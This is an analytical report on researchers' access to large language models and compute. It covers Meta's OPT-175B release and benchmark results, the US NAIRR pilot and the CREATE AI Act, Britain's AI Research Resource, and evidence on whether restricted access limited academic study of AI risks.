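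Meta prioritized applicants who linked to earlier publications, had an email address at an academic institution or industry laboratory, and explained in detail what they planned to do. Its staff checked each request by hand before sending a download link. These checks helped keep out people who might misuse the model, but they also favored established researchers. A new doctoral student with no publications had a weaker application than a professor, and an independent researcher or journalist had a weaker one still.

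In May, Meta had also promised access to people in government and civil society. But people at civil rights groups or regulators had no academic or industry laboratory address, so they did not meet one of the three conditions for priority. Some of them may have been among the 290 unidentified recipients. The request for a detailed plan also suited some kinds of research better than others, because a test for a known bias is easier to describe in advance than a search for failures that nobody has noticed yet.

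Meta published no figures on refusals, so the number of people these rules excluded is unknown. It also did not report how many of the 668 recipients managed to run the model.

Meta's program reached far more institutions than OpenAI's academic program had by September 2020. But by July 2022, anyone in a supported country could pay to use GPT-3, and BLOOM had been publicly downloadable for two weeks.

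### OPT-175B compared with GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT on 16 standard language tasks, such as choosing a sensible ending for a story, and followed OpenAI's methods as closely as they could. With no worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B did about as well as GPT-3 on ten tasks and worse on three. Results on the other three were erratic for both families of models, probably because the tests were small, one with only 56 questions.

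The comparison is less clear when the prompt includes worked examples. Zhang and colleagues describe the two models as similar on average in the paper's text, but write in the chart's caption that OPT lags behind. On one reading test, they could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when they ran GPT-3 themselves through the API, so part of the difference may come from how each team set up its tests.

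Small changes in how a model is tested can greatly affect its score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford study of 30 models, tested OPT-175B on choosing how a passage continues. The model scored 79.1% when the researchers presented each possible ending separately. When they listed the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam, it scored 30.2%, close to the result expected from guessing.

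The next table shows Zhang and colleagues' results on hate speech and stereotypes. The GPT-3 figures come from the version in OpenAI's API.

| Test | Best possible score | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing racist or sexist statements, no examples | 1 | 0.628 | 0.667 |
| The same, one example | 1 | 0.616 | 0.713 |
| The same, several examples and three possible answers | 1 | 0.672 | 0.812 |
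| CrowS-Pairs: preference for stereotyped sentences | 50 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| StereoSet: preference for stereotypes | 50 | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| StereoSet: preference for meaningful text | 100 | 77.6 | 74.8 |
| StereoSet: combined score | 100 | 60.8 | 60.0 |

CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ in the group they describe. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so a model that showed no bias either way would score 50. OPT-175B was more biased than GPT-3 in seven of nine categories, including race (68.6 against 64.7). The two tied on disability, and OPT-175B was less biased on religion (68.6 against 73.3). The overall difference of 2.3 points could be due to chance, since the test has only about 1,500 pairs.

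StereoSet also checks whether the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one, because a model that chose at random would otherwise look perfectly fair. The combined score is:

combined = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

For OPT-175B this is 74.8 × 40.1 ÷ 50, or 60.0. The model was slightly less biased than GPT-3 on this test but also slightly worse at language, and the two differences nearly cancel.

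To measure toxicity, Zhang and colleagues had each model continue 10,000 prompts 25 times each. OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. The researchers suspected that the Reddit discussions in its training data had made it better at both recognizing and producing abuse. Support for the claim about recognizing abuse is weak, since in the Stanford study OPT-175B was right only 50.1% of the time when it judged whether online comments were toxic, which is no better than guessing.

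Overall, OPT-175B was a fair substitute for the original GPT-3, with similar general ability and stereotypes but more toxic output. But being similar to GPT-3 did not make it typical of large models. When Zeng and colleagues ran StereoSet on their own model, GLM-130B, it had better overall scores than OPT-175B and GPT-3.

### Whether the findings applied to closed models

By the time OPT-175B came out, OpenAI was also selling models that it had trained further to follow instructions, but OPT-175B had no such training. Zhang and colleagues found that when someone gave it an instruction, it tended to write a dialogue beginning with the instruction instead of carrying it out. They had also left out the known methods for reducing toxicity because they wanted to replicate GPT-3.

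*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compared OPT-175B with three of OpenAI's models. It tested whether a model answers better when the examples in its prompt include explanations and it has to explain its answer before giving it. One set of questions required the model to combine two facts from a list, such as who was a student and who spent time with whom. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these questions.

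| Model | Answer only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 40.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 | 47.1 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 | 58.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 86.9 |

A researcher with only OPT-175B would have concluded that explanations do not help on this task. That conclusion was also correct for the original GPT-3, but not for text-davinci-002, the most accurate of the four models. On the other two sets of questions, explaining before answering also helped text-davinci-002, while the results for OPT-175B and GPT-3 were mixed.

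The model Ye and Durrett could study in depth behaved differently from text-davinci-002, the one that worked best. They could not find out why, because OpenAI had not published how text-davinci-002 differed from InstructGPT. They wrote of text-davinci-002 that "we hesitate to make scientific claims about the results it yields".

Bias findings did not always carry over either. The Stanford study tested models with questions about people from different social groups. In some questions the text does not contain the answer, and a biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype. Only the three most accurate models, including text-davinci-002 (89.5% correct), showed biases that matched common prejudices. All the others, including OPT-175B, leaned the opposite way, but this may mean little because none of them got more than 40% right on a test where guessing gives about 33%. OPT-175B was probably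 too weak at this task to show the bias that a better model would.

*GPTBIAS* (2023), which used prompts written to provoke biased answers, gave the 66-billion-parameter OPT model a bias score of 0.89 for both race and sexual orientation. ChatGPT scored only 0.148 overall, but 0.48 for gender. These scores cover different categories and can't be compared exactly, but anyone who had used OPT to estimate ChatGPT's bias would have greatly overestimated it.

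Evidence about how models learn from plain text transferred better, at least between open models. Outside researchers could not check whether findings about OPT's internal workings also held for GPT-3, because they did not have GPT-3's weights.

### What researchers did with OPT

Meta's July post lists eleven research topics from the requests, and most are applications, such as designing proteins, proving theorems, compressing data and translating languages for which little text exists. Only one, "bias analysis in survey interview research", mentions bias. Moderating online platforms is somewhat related to safety, and another topic concerns using language to make other kinds of data interpretable. Meta selected the list from what people planned to do, so it is weak evidence of what they later did. Published studies show that some researchers used OPT to examine the problems Meta had named.

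The Stanford study tested 30 models, including OPT-175B, for accuracy, fairness, toxicity and other properties. OPT-175B predicted tweets in African American English much less well than tweets in White English, needing 2.114 bits of information per byte of text compared with 1.506, or 40% more. Even so, it had the best result of any model on that test. The researchers paid $38,001 to use the commercial APIs and used about 19,500 GPU-hours to run the open models.

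An API could also have supplied the output and word probabilities needed for this kind of testing. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) required the weights, because it examined which parts of a large model let it learn a task from examples in the prompt. The researchers used the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, which has 4,608 attention heads, small components that relate words in the text to one another. They calculated how sensitive the model's answers were to each head, then removed the heads a tenth at a time, starting with the least important, and tested the model again on 14 tasks.

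Average accuracy hardly changed until Bansal and colleagues had removed about 70% of the attention heads. Many of the heads that mattered for one task also mattered for others. Some were induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had proposed that such heads drive in-context learning, but had studied models of at most 13 billion parameters. Bansal and colleagues found them in a model five times as large, though other heads were important too. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later extended this work by disabling induction heads and measuring the effect on particular tasks.

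Bansal, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, did this work as an intern at Amazon, where the other authors worked. Although Amazon had plenty of GPUs, the team chose the 66-billion-parameter model because it was the largest of its type that anyone could download. This suggests that having to apply for OPT-175B could put people off even when they had enough hardware.

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, did use the full OPT-175B, along with five smaller models. They studied how models come to reject false or implausible text. To produce examples of such text, they combined a small model with a large one:

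score of a word = probability under the small model − probability under the large model

The researchers generated passages that the small model rated as likely and the large one did not, by repeatedly choosing words with high scores. The passages were grammatical but often made little sense, as in "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to these passages at different points in its training. The probability rose early on for every model, and later fell for the larger models but not for the smallest. The finished GPT-Neo models from EleutherAI showed the same pattern across sizes, so it was not unique to OPT.

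The study by Xia and colleagues is relevant to why language models make things up. It required checkpoints from the training of OPT-175B, which they got from OPT's developers. Six of the eight authors worked at Meta and the other two at Princeton, and some had helped build OPT. Researchers with no connection to Meta would have found the study harder to do with only the May release.

The two of these studies that examined the internals of the largest models therefore depended on companies. Academics without such partners could work on the smaller OPT models, and continued to do so long after better models had appeared. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), for example, tracked an OPT model through its training to see when it began to assign higher probability to ungrammatical sentences than to correct ones.

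### From Galactica to the open models of 2026

Meta continued to publish weights. In November 2022 it released Galactica, a family of models trained on scientific text, with up to 120 billion parameters. It also opened a public demo, but closed it after three days because users had shown that Galactica wrote convincing scientific nonsense. The weights stayed available, so researchers could still use the models.

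On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, which Fortune (2023) described as newer and more advanced than OPT-175B. Researchers again had to apply, and Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* repeated OPT's bans on commercial, military and surveillance use. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to copy. OpenAI had cited this risk when it kept GPT-3 behind an API. People whom the application process had left out could also now get the model.

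LLaMA was much easier to use than OPT-175B. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most tasks. Its weights take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they fit on one data-center GPU, whereas OPT-175B needed at least five. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, on July 18, 2023, and allowed most businesses to use it commercially (Meta, 2023).

By 2026, researchers could download many models from several companies. Qwen3, from China's Alibaba, comes in sizes from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, so laboratories can use it whether they have one GPU or a cluster. These models processed far more tokens in training than OPT-175B, which processed 300 billion. In *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects*, Madhavan (2026) gives figures of 36 trillion for Qwen3, about 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4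 Pro, released in April 2026.

The best open models have also moved closer to the best closed ones. OPT-175B roughly matched a model that OpenAI had described two years earlier. In late 2022, the Stanford study still found a consistent accuracy gap between open and restricted models, although OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B had narrowed it considerably within a year. As of December 2026, the best downloadable models are Chinese and only months behind the strongest closed models on the market. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is larger than public comparisons suggest.

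## Objections to the public resource and what was built

The NAIRR Task Force (2023) proposed that the United States spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, a public service that would give researchers computing power, data and support. Critics had objected to the idea since 2021. Some thought it would strengthen the companies that already dominated AI research, and others thought the government didn't need to build anything because companies already sold computing power. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has since run a pilot, much smaller than the task force's plan, and Britain has set up its own resource. The results of these two projects provide evidence on some of the objections.

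### Dependence on cloud companies

The most detailed criticism came from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, in their comment to the task force, *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021). They argued that AI had advanced since the early 2010s because a few companies had amassed computing power and web data, and that scientific breakthroughs had contributed little. In the short or medium term, they said, nobody else could build and maintain enough computing power for large-scale AI research, so the government would have to license it from the same companies. These companies also influence how people do AI research, because they supply the software and tools researchers use. A public resource would therefore give them more money, make academics more dependent on them, and make the companies harder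 to regulate.

As evidence, AI Now Institute and Data & Society pointed to the resource's supporters. A national security commission had recommended a public-private partnership, partly to avoid the start-up costs of a government data center. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. John Etchemendy, a director of the Stanford institute that had led the campaign for the resource, had told the journal *Science* that building a supercomputer center would be a mistake because it would be obsolete within a few years.

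Meredith Whittaker, who signed the comment as AI Now's faculty director, called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*. She noted that even the CIA rented its AI infrastructure from Amazon. The comment also cites her essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*, published in the magazine *Interactions* later in 2021, which compares the technology companies' influence on academic AI with the US military's influence on research during the Cold War.

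In The Hill article *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan replied that companies already controlled AI research and would gain more control without a public resource. They added that companies could veto unwelcome research, citing Facebook's dismissal of its own studies of how Instagram harmed teenage girls. They wanted the government to pay for commercial cloud credits at first and to build public facilities for the long term. Three of the four held posts at the Stanford institute that had campaigned for the resource.

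They accept that public money would go to cloud companies in the early years, so the strength of their reply depends on whether the public facilities are built later. Companies also had a say in the planning. According to NSF, the task force's members included Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud, which could expect to sell services to such a resource. A coalition of civil rights and technology groups had complained that nobody on the task force represented civil rights.

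### Research that needs little computing

AI Now and Data & Society also thought the plan took too narrow a view of AI research. Much of the evidence about harm from AI came from lawyers, anthropologists, historians and community groups. Interviewing people whom an algorithm has denied government benefits, for example, doesn't require a supercomputer. The two organizations proposed spending the money on scholarships for underrepresented students, fellowships for social scientists in federal agencies, and public meetings where affected communities could influence the design of AI systems. They said NSF could do some of this through its AI research institutes, in which it had already invested $220 million, but should stop companies from co-funding those institutes.

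The Stanford authors answered that the resource would itself bring in social scientists and humanities scholars. They expected it to let more people audit AI systems and to open up data that only a few researchers could then obtain, on subjects such as labor markets and the justice system.

A public resource would provide access to computers and data, but it would not pay salaries. The 2022 Georgetown survey gives critics some support on this point. Respondents asked the government for grants more often than for compute, and about half would have spent a doubled budget on staff first. Most were technical researchers who had published at leading AI venues, so the survey provides little evidence of how many historians or lawyers would have used either grants or compute.

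AI Now and Data & Society also warned that even anonymized government records could expose people's private lives, and that methods for preventing this worked better in theory than in practice. They wanted the task force to recommend a pause until the problem was solved. The Stanford authors offered only the assurance that the government would release the data in a way that preserved privacy, which assumes that this can be done.

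### Commercial credits as an alternative

Critics who favored free markets thought the government should rely on private companies to give academics cloud credits. This description comes from The Hill, where the Stanford authors argued against the idea, so it may leave out the best case for it. With credits, researchers can start work on up-to-date hardware at once, and the government does not have to guess years ahead which chips they will need.

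The Stanford authors replied that many universities had found commercial cloud services three to eight times as expensive as building their own systems. The prices that Khandelwal and colleagues collected for a server with eight A100s fit the lower end of this range, although the purchase price did not include electricity or staff.

Owning machines is cheaper than renting them only if they stay busy. A laboratory that needs a thousand GPUs for two months and then none for a year would waste most of the money it spent buying them. Sharing a machine among many universities helps, because one group can use it while another prepares its next experiment. But a cloud company also spreads the cost over many customers, so sharing alone is not a reason to prefer a public system to a commercial one.

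The article's other example is less relevant. Until 2008, the US Geological Survey charged about $600 for a satellite image. When it made the images free, scientists used them much more, with estimated benefits of $3–4 billion a year. This is a good argument for free access but not for government ownership of the computers, because credits would also make computing free for the researcher.

### Public compute and harmful uses

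Another possible objection is that wider access to compute could spread dangerous capabilities. Someone could use public GPUs to remove a model's safeguards or to train a model for a harmful purpose. AI Now and Data & Society raised a related concern about ordinary commercial use. They pointed out that reviewers could reject a bad proposal but had little control over how a model was used afterwards. A company could secretly use an academic model in ways its makers had never intended. They asked for independent reviewers with enough time and money to monitor projects after approving them and, at a minimum, for a statement of each project's social impact.

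One way to reduce this risk is to give priority to safety research, as the NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals did. It listed work on testing and verifying AI systems, improving their accuracy while controlling bias, making them easier to interpret, protecting them against attacks, and ensuring that they meet safety guarantees. The pilot considered other projects only secondarily. This policy makes safety research more likely but does not remove the risk, because people who study attacks on models may discover new ones.

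The danger a public resource adds depends on what people can do without it. Academics can already fine-tune small open models on a few of their own GPUs. Training one of the most capable models from scratch takes far more computing than an applicant to the pilot could expect to receive. The objection would be stronger if the government offered single projects tens of thousands of modern GPUs.

### What the pilot provided

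NSF started the pilot in January 2024, and 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofit organizations have since taken part. Researchers apply for time on a participating computer or credits from a partner. In the first round, 35 projects received access, eight of them to computers supported by the Department of Energy, according to the department's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

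*The NAIRR Pilot*, by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated the pilot's compute in 2024. The first six systems, which all belonged to federal laboratories or academic computing centers, could together perform 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, about as many as 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta and Microsoft had each reportedly bought more than 150,000 H100s.

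Most of these public computers were also used for other science, so AI projects got only part of their time. CSET counted about 3.3 million hours allocated to AI projects, some for single GPUs and some for whole servers. If every chip ran at its theoretical maximum, this came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. At the efficiency Meta achieved with OPT-175B, a little under half of the maximum, the entire allocation would have been enough to train that model three or four times, but too little to train GPT-4.

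Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, accounted for 87.5% of the capacity, and the laboratory planned to retire it in October 2024. The other five systems combined were equivalent to only about 625 H100s. Summit was also unsuitable for small projects, since applicants had to need at least a fifth of the machine.

Typical users of the NAIRR pilot needed much less computing than it takes to train a large language model. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* gives the example of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry and whose team received 5,000 hours on a computer in Texas to model how antibodies and other proteins interact. Training the language model OPT-175B, by contrast, took at least 810,000 GPU-hours. The pilot could therefore support an ambitious scientific project, but it did not enable academics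 to train models like those of the leading companies.

### Gifts from companies

The pilot's public computers are evidence against the claim that the government would have to license everything from large technology companies. The companies also donated their services, whereas critics had expected the government to pay for them. The table lists some of the contributions, as described by NSF.

| Partner | Contribution |
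|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, and access to leading models |
| Voltage Park, a cloud company | One million GPU-hours |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours toward training a foundation model for science |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects |
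| Anthropic | API access for 10 researchers working on climate change |

These gifts were large compared with the public contribution. If Voltage Park's GPU-hours were on H100s, its gift alone was worth about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP by CSET's conversion, close to the total CSET had counted for the public systems in 2024. CSET left out the companies' contributions, so its figures make the pilot look more independent of industry than it was.

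The companies also chose what to offer. Anthropic's access was for climate research, and OpenAI's credits paid for use of its models. Neither offer included the weights of a closed model, so neither helped safety researchers who needed those weights. The partners can also stop giving, and researchers who have learned to use a company's platform may later pay to stay on it.

So far, the predicted large direct subsidy has not materialized, but the evidence supports the broader worry about dependence. It is not yet known whether the donations turned researchers into customers or made the companies harder to regulate.

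### People, privacy and safety projects

Experience with the pilot partly supports the argument that researchers needed more than computers. EDUCAUSE's *At the Intersection of AI and High-Performance Computing* describes a survey in which many users needed extra guidance or had trouble getting started. Others didn't know what was available or preferred to develop their programs on their own machines first.

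To help people learn, NSF's pilot supported more than 6,000 students, and one company offered online programming notebooks for 20,000. But from April 2025, while still offering this help, NSF ended many grants that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that some of these grants dealt with detecting deepfakes and other aspects of AI. A team that loses its grant can't use free GPU time to pay its staff. The cuts came from a separate policy, so they don't show that the resource took money from social research.

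The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR Secure, a part of the resource that explores ways to study sensitive data safely. Its partners include Palantir, a data analysis company, and Datavant, which links health records while protecting patients' identities. These arrangements show that the government took privacy seriously, but they do not show that it solved the problem. They also gave companies a role in handling the data, which would probably not have reassured AI Now and Data & Society.

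It is harder to tell how much safety research the pilot produced. The first projects included studies of language model safety, and NSF mentions later work on deepfakes and AI safety. But its totals do not separate safety projects from the rest, so it is unclear whether the priority in the first call had much effect. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* describes a later list of five research areas: AI safety, reliability, security and privacy; health; agriculture and utilities; manufacturing; and the environment. Steering compute toward safety was therefore feasible, but its results remain untested. The objection about dangerous capabilities also remains untested, since the pilot was too small to show what would happen if many more people could train large models.

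### The operations center

The pilot was due to end in January 2026. On September 1, NSF announced an operations center to turn it into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center runs the operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, whose director, Dan Stanzione, had served on the task force. The operations center will run a single website for applicants, coordinate the organizations that supply computers and data, and train and support users.

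NSF awarded the center $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The task force had planned about $60 million a year for the organization that would operate the resource, more than eight times as much. A smaller resource needs less administration, and the two centers in Texas and California already have staff and software to build on. Even so, the $7 million has to cover user support for the whole country, and the pilot's users found its support lacking.

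The award pays for coordination, not a new supercomputer, so the computing has to come from other public programs and from partners. One such program is the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, for which NSF announced $100 million in August 2026. Together, the award and the hubs program amount to about 5% of the $2.6 billion in the original plan. This percentage understates the total value of the resource because it excludes donations and the supercomputers that federal agencies were already paying for. Still, little new public money has followed the plan, which is why companies' contributions matter so much.

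This weakens the Stanford authors' reply to AI Now and Data & Society. In The Hill, the four had defended payments to cloud companies as a temporary measure while the government built public facilities. The government avoided most of the payments, but it has put little new money into building such facilities.

### The CREATE AI Act

Two bills, both named the CREATE AI Act, would give the resource a basis in law. The House version dates from March 2025, and the House science committee approved it 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, the last action listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) on April 29, and it went to the Senate commerce committee.

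The Senate bill would require NSF to establish the resource within a year of becoming law. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), the House bill would require this only if NSF's director judged the pilot a success. Both bills would let NSF charge some users but require a free tier. Neither bill authorizes a specific amount of money, so passing them would not restore the task force's budget.

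The House bill directs NSF to seek partners who will donate resources, which would write the pilot's reliance on gifts into law. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies, among the bill's supporters. Industry support fits the prediction that companies would benefit, but they may also want more people with training in AI. The committee says it adopted an amendment to make the resource's components interoperable, which could limit dependence by making it easier for a researcher to move a project from one company's platform to another.

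Neither bill requires NSF to give priority to safety or interpretability projects. The House version calls for training in safety and a review of resources for safety problems. The Senate version would encourage researchers to publish software developed with the resource as open source. That would help others check and reuse their work, but make it harder to control the spread of any dangerous tools.

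### Britain's AI Research Resource

The British government instead paid for new machines. It put £250 million into the first stage of its AI Research Resource, which consists of two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and the larger Isambard-AI at Bristol. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, the government confirmed the money for Isambard-AI in late 2023, early users started on a small first phase about a year later, and the full system opened to researchers in August 2025.

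This is strong evidence against the claim that no public institution could build such a resource in the short or medium term. The British machines still depend on industry for parts and expertise. Dawn, for example, is a partnership between Cambridge, Intel and Dell, according to the government's page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. But a university that owns its computer can decide who uses it, which is harder when it relies on a company's credits.

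Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, describes a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities had used the two supercomputers for 414 projects. The consultants called the speed of construction "remarkable". In their survey, the great majority of users said the benefits were worth the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

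A survey of users is likely to give a favorable picture because it leaves out researchers who never got access. It also can't show whether the same money would have done more good as grants or commercial credits. A companion report estimated that Britain's public spending on AI compute would return six pounds for every pound, but the estimate covers much more than the two supercomputers and doesn't test the cheaper alternatives.

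Etchemendy's warning about obsolescence was partly right. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th place in a worldwide ranking of supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. But a machine that drops a few places is still useful, and researchers kept using Summit for years after it lost the top position. Public supercomputers need regular replacement, but the British record gives no reason to think they become useless within a few years.

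Keeping up with demand may be harder. The consultants found that the first two machines met demand during the study period, but they also saw signs that capacity was already becoming a constraint. Part of the pressure came from Sovereign AI, a government-backed fund that gives start-ups computing time as well as money. The resource is free for academics, start-ups and other small companies, according to DSIT (2026), the government's science department at the time. The government has promised more than £1 billion to make it at least twenty times as large by 2030. Academics' share of that capacity will depend on how much the government gives to companies.

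Forecasts of how much compute Britain will need are much less certain. Salmon reports an estimate by another consultancy, Technopolis, that demand is now 33–40 billion H100-hours a year and will reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. The same study attributes about 15% of current demand to national facilities. Together, these figures imply that more than half a million H100s are running all year in national facilities, far more than Britain has. At least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else, so they are a poor guide to how large a public resource should be.

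## Whether restricted access limited academic study of risks

Supporters of public compute and open weights argued that academics could not properly study the risks of large language models without better access to them. This argument combines three claims that need different evidence. Limited access may have led academics to publish fewer studies of the largest models' risks, or to publish different kinds of studies. It may also have made their studies less independent of the companies and harder for others to repeat.

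### From openness to scrutiny

Besiroglu and colleagues made the most detailed argument that the compute divide reduces outside scrutiny. They expected academics to play a smaller part in testing and criticizing large models, and supported this with two sets of figures about openness.

One set of counts covers BERT, which anyone could download from late 2018. It includes NeurIPS papers that mentioned BERT or either of two models derived from it and were confirmed to have studied or adapted such a model. There were 20 of these papers in 2019, 34 in 2020 and 65 in 2021. The conference also grew, so their share of all its papers rose less steeply, from 1.4% to 2.8%.

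Researchers clearly used BERT, a model they could download. But the count of conference papers on BERT includes papers that modified it to build a better model, and it does not separate out studies of bias, privacy or misuse. BERT was also far smaller than GPT-3, with about 340 million parameters in its larger version. The count also lacks a comparison with a closed model. Finding far fewer papers on GPT-3 at the same conferences would have been better evidence that access mattered.

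The other set of figures covers computer code. In a random sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, 94 introduced a new machine learning model, and the authors of 69 of these published their code. Besiroglu and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of publishing code changed with the share of authors from industry. (The odds are the probability of publishing divided by the probability of not publishing.) Purely academic teams published their code 81.4% of the time, and the odds for a purely industrial team were 21.9% of theirs:

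academic odds = 0.814 ÷ 0.186 ≈ 4.4

industry odds = 0.219 × 4.4 ≈ 0.96, or a probability of about 49%

In one analysis of 94 papers, industry teams were about 32 percentage points less likely to release code. The sample is small, so the estimate is very uncertain, and the reported standard error is compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 2 to 62 points. Code is less useful than weights for studying a finished model, since a group with the code for a model like GPT-3 would still have to train it.

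Besiroglu and colleagues reasoned that if companies build most of the large models and share less, fewer outsiders can test those models, so the models get less scrutiny. Each step is plausible, but they inferred the last one without counting studies of risks, and wrote only that limited release "may reduce" outside scrutiny. In support, they cited, among other works, a May 2022 call by four Stanford researchers for common rules on access.

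Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) objected in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that each developer was setting its own policy for releasing models. Microsoft, for example, provided an API only to selected academics. Liang and colleagues thought outsiders from many disciplines and cultures needed to examine the models because no single organization could foresee all the risks. They also accepted that a careless release could cause serious harm.

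One proposal was for a board to review researchers' requests for access to models. A developer would announce which models were available, and applicants would submit two or three pages on their goals, the type of access they needed and how they would handle ethical and security risks. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess each application. The developer would make the final decision, but the public would be able to see when it went against the board's advice.

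The proposal would have made refusals more visible, but companies would still have controlled access. It includes no data on how much research existing policies had prevented.

### The number of studies

No one appears to have published a count of risk studies by model and type of access. Such a count would need to show, for example, how many academic papers tested GPT-3 for bias each year, and how many tested GPT-2, OPT-175B or BLOOM. It would also need to account for how widely each model is used, since researchers have more reason to study a model that millions of people use. Without such a count, the best evidence comes from individual studies and from counts of all safety papers.

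*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), one of the best-known criticisms of large language models, required no access to one. Bender, Gebru and colleagues drew on published research and reported no experiments of their own. They discussed the environmental cost of training, the prejudices in text collected from the web, and readers' tendency to find meaning in fluent text that has none behind it. They also argued that the pursuit of high test scores diverted effort from research on real language understanding.

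A researcher can make these arguments from published descriptions of the models and their training data, but someone has to run a particular model to find out how often it produces prejudiced text.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a 2022 Stanford study, evaluated 30 models from 12 organizations. The table shows how the researchers got access to the models.

| Access | Models tested | Examples | How the researchers ran them |
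|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 | BLOOM, OPT-175B, GLM-130B | About 19,500 GPU-hours on a shared network of university and company computers |
| Commercial API | 17 | GPT-3, text-davinci-002 | $38,001 at list prices, covered by credits from the companies |
| Special permission | 3 | Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model | Developers covered the cost |
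| None | 0 | Google's PaLM and LaMDA, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla | Not possible |

A determined academic group could therefore study most of the prominent models, including some that the public could not use. Yet *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* also shows that others had done little testing. Earlier publications had results for each model on an average of only 17.9% of the paper's 16 core tests, and the Stanford team raised this to 96%.

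Restricted access can't be the whole reason for these gaps. The Stanford team knew of no earlier public results for YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model from the Russian company Yandex, even though anyone could download it. The team also knew of none for a Cohere model that customers could use through an API. Some of these models were only months old, so other researchers had little time to test them.

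Testing one model cost a moderate amount by the standards of this field. At list prices, the Stanford tests of the largest GPT-3 cost $8,440. Testing OPT-175B took 3,400 GPU-hours, which would be about $6,800 at $2 per GPU-hour, or 18 days on a server with eight A100s. A funded laboratory could have afforded either, but a student without a grant or free credits probably could not.

Another possible explanation is that few people were working on such risks yet. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. They found only 34 papers on AI safety in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, compared with 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. There were already 318 papers on AI ethics in 2020, and 1,213 in 2025.

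Their narrow definition of safety covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing very capable systems. Most studies of social bias in language models count as ethics, so the 34 safety papers leave out much of the relevant work. But the 318 ethics papers dealt with every kind of AI, from facial recognition to credit scoring, so only some concerned language models. The sorting was also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 131 labels that differed from a second model's and judged the original label correct in 96 cases.

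It is unlikely that many academics were ready to study the dangers of GPT-3 in 2020 and were stopped only by OpenAI's waiting list. The Georgetown survey gives a similar impression of AI research in general, since its respondents named people and data as the limit on their work more often than compute.

Academic careers also reward work other than research on risks. Hao and colleagues classified 47% of foundation-model papers from 2022 to 2024 as mainly about new algorithms and 32% as empirical studies of existing models and methods. A careful test of someone else's model can be harder to present as an original contribution than a new algorithm, although this probably discouraged risk research on open models as much as on closed ones.

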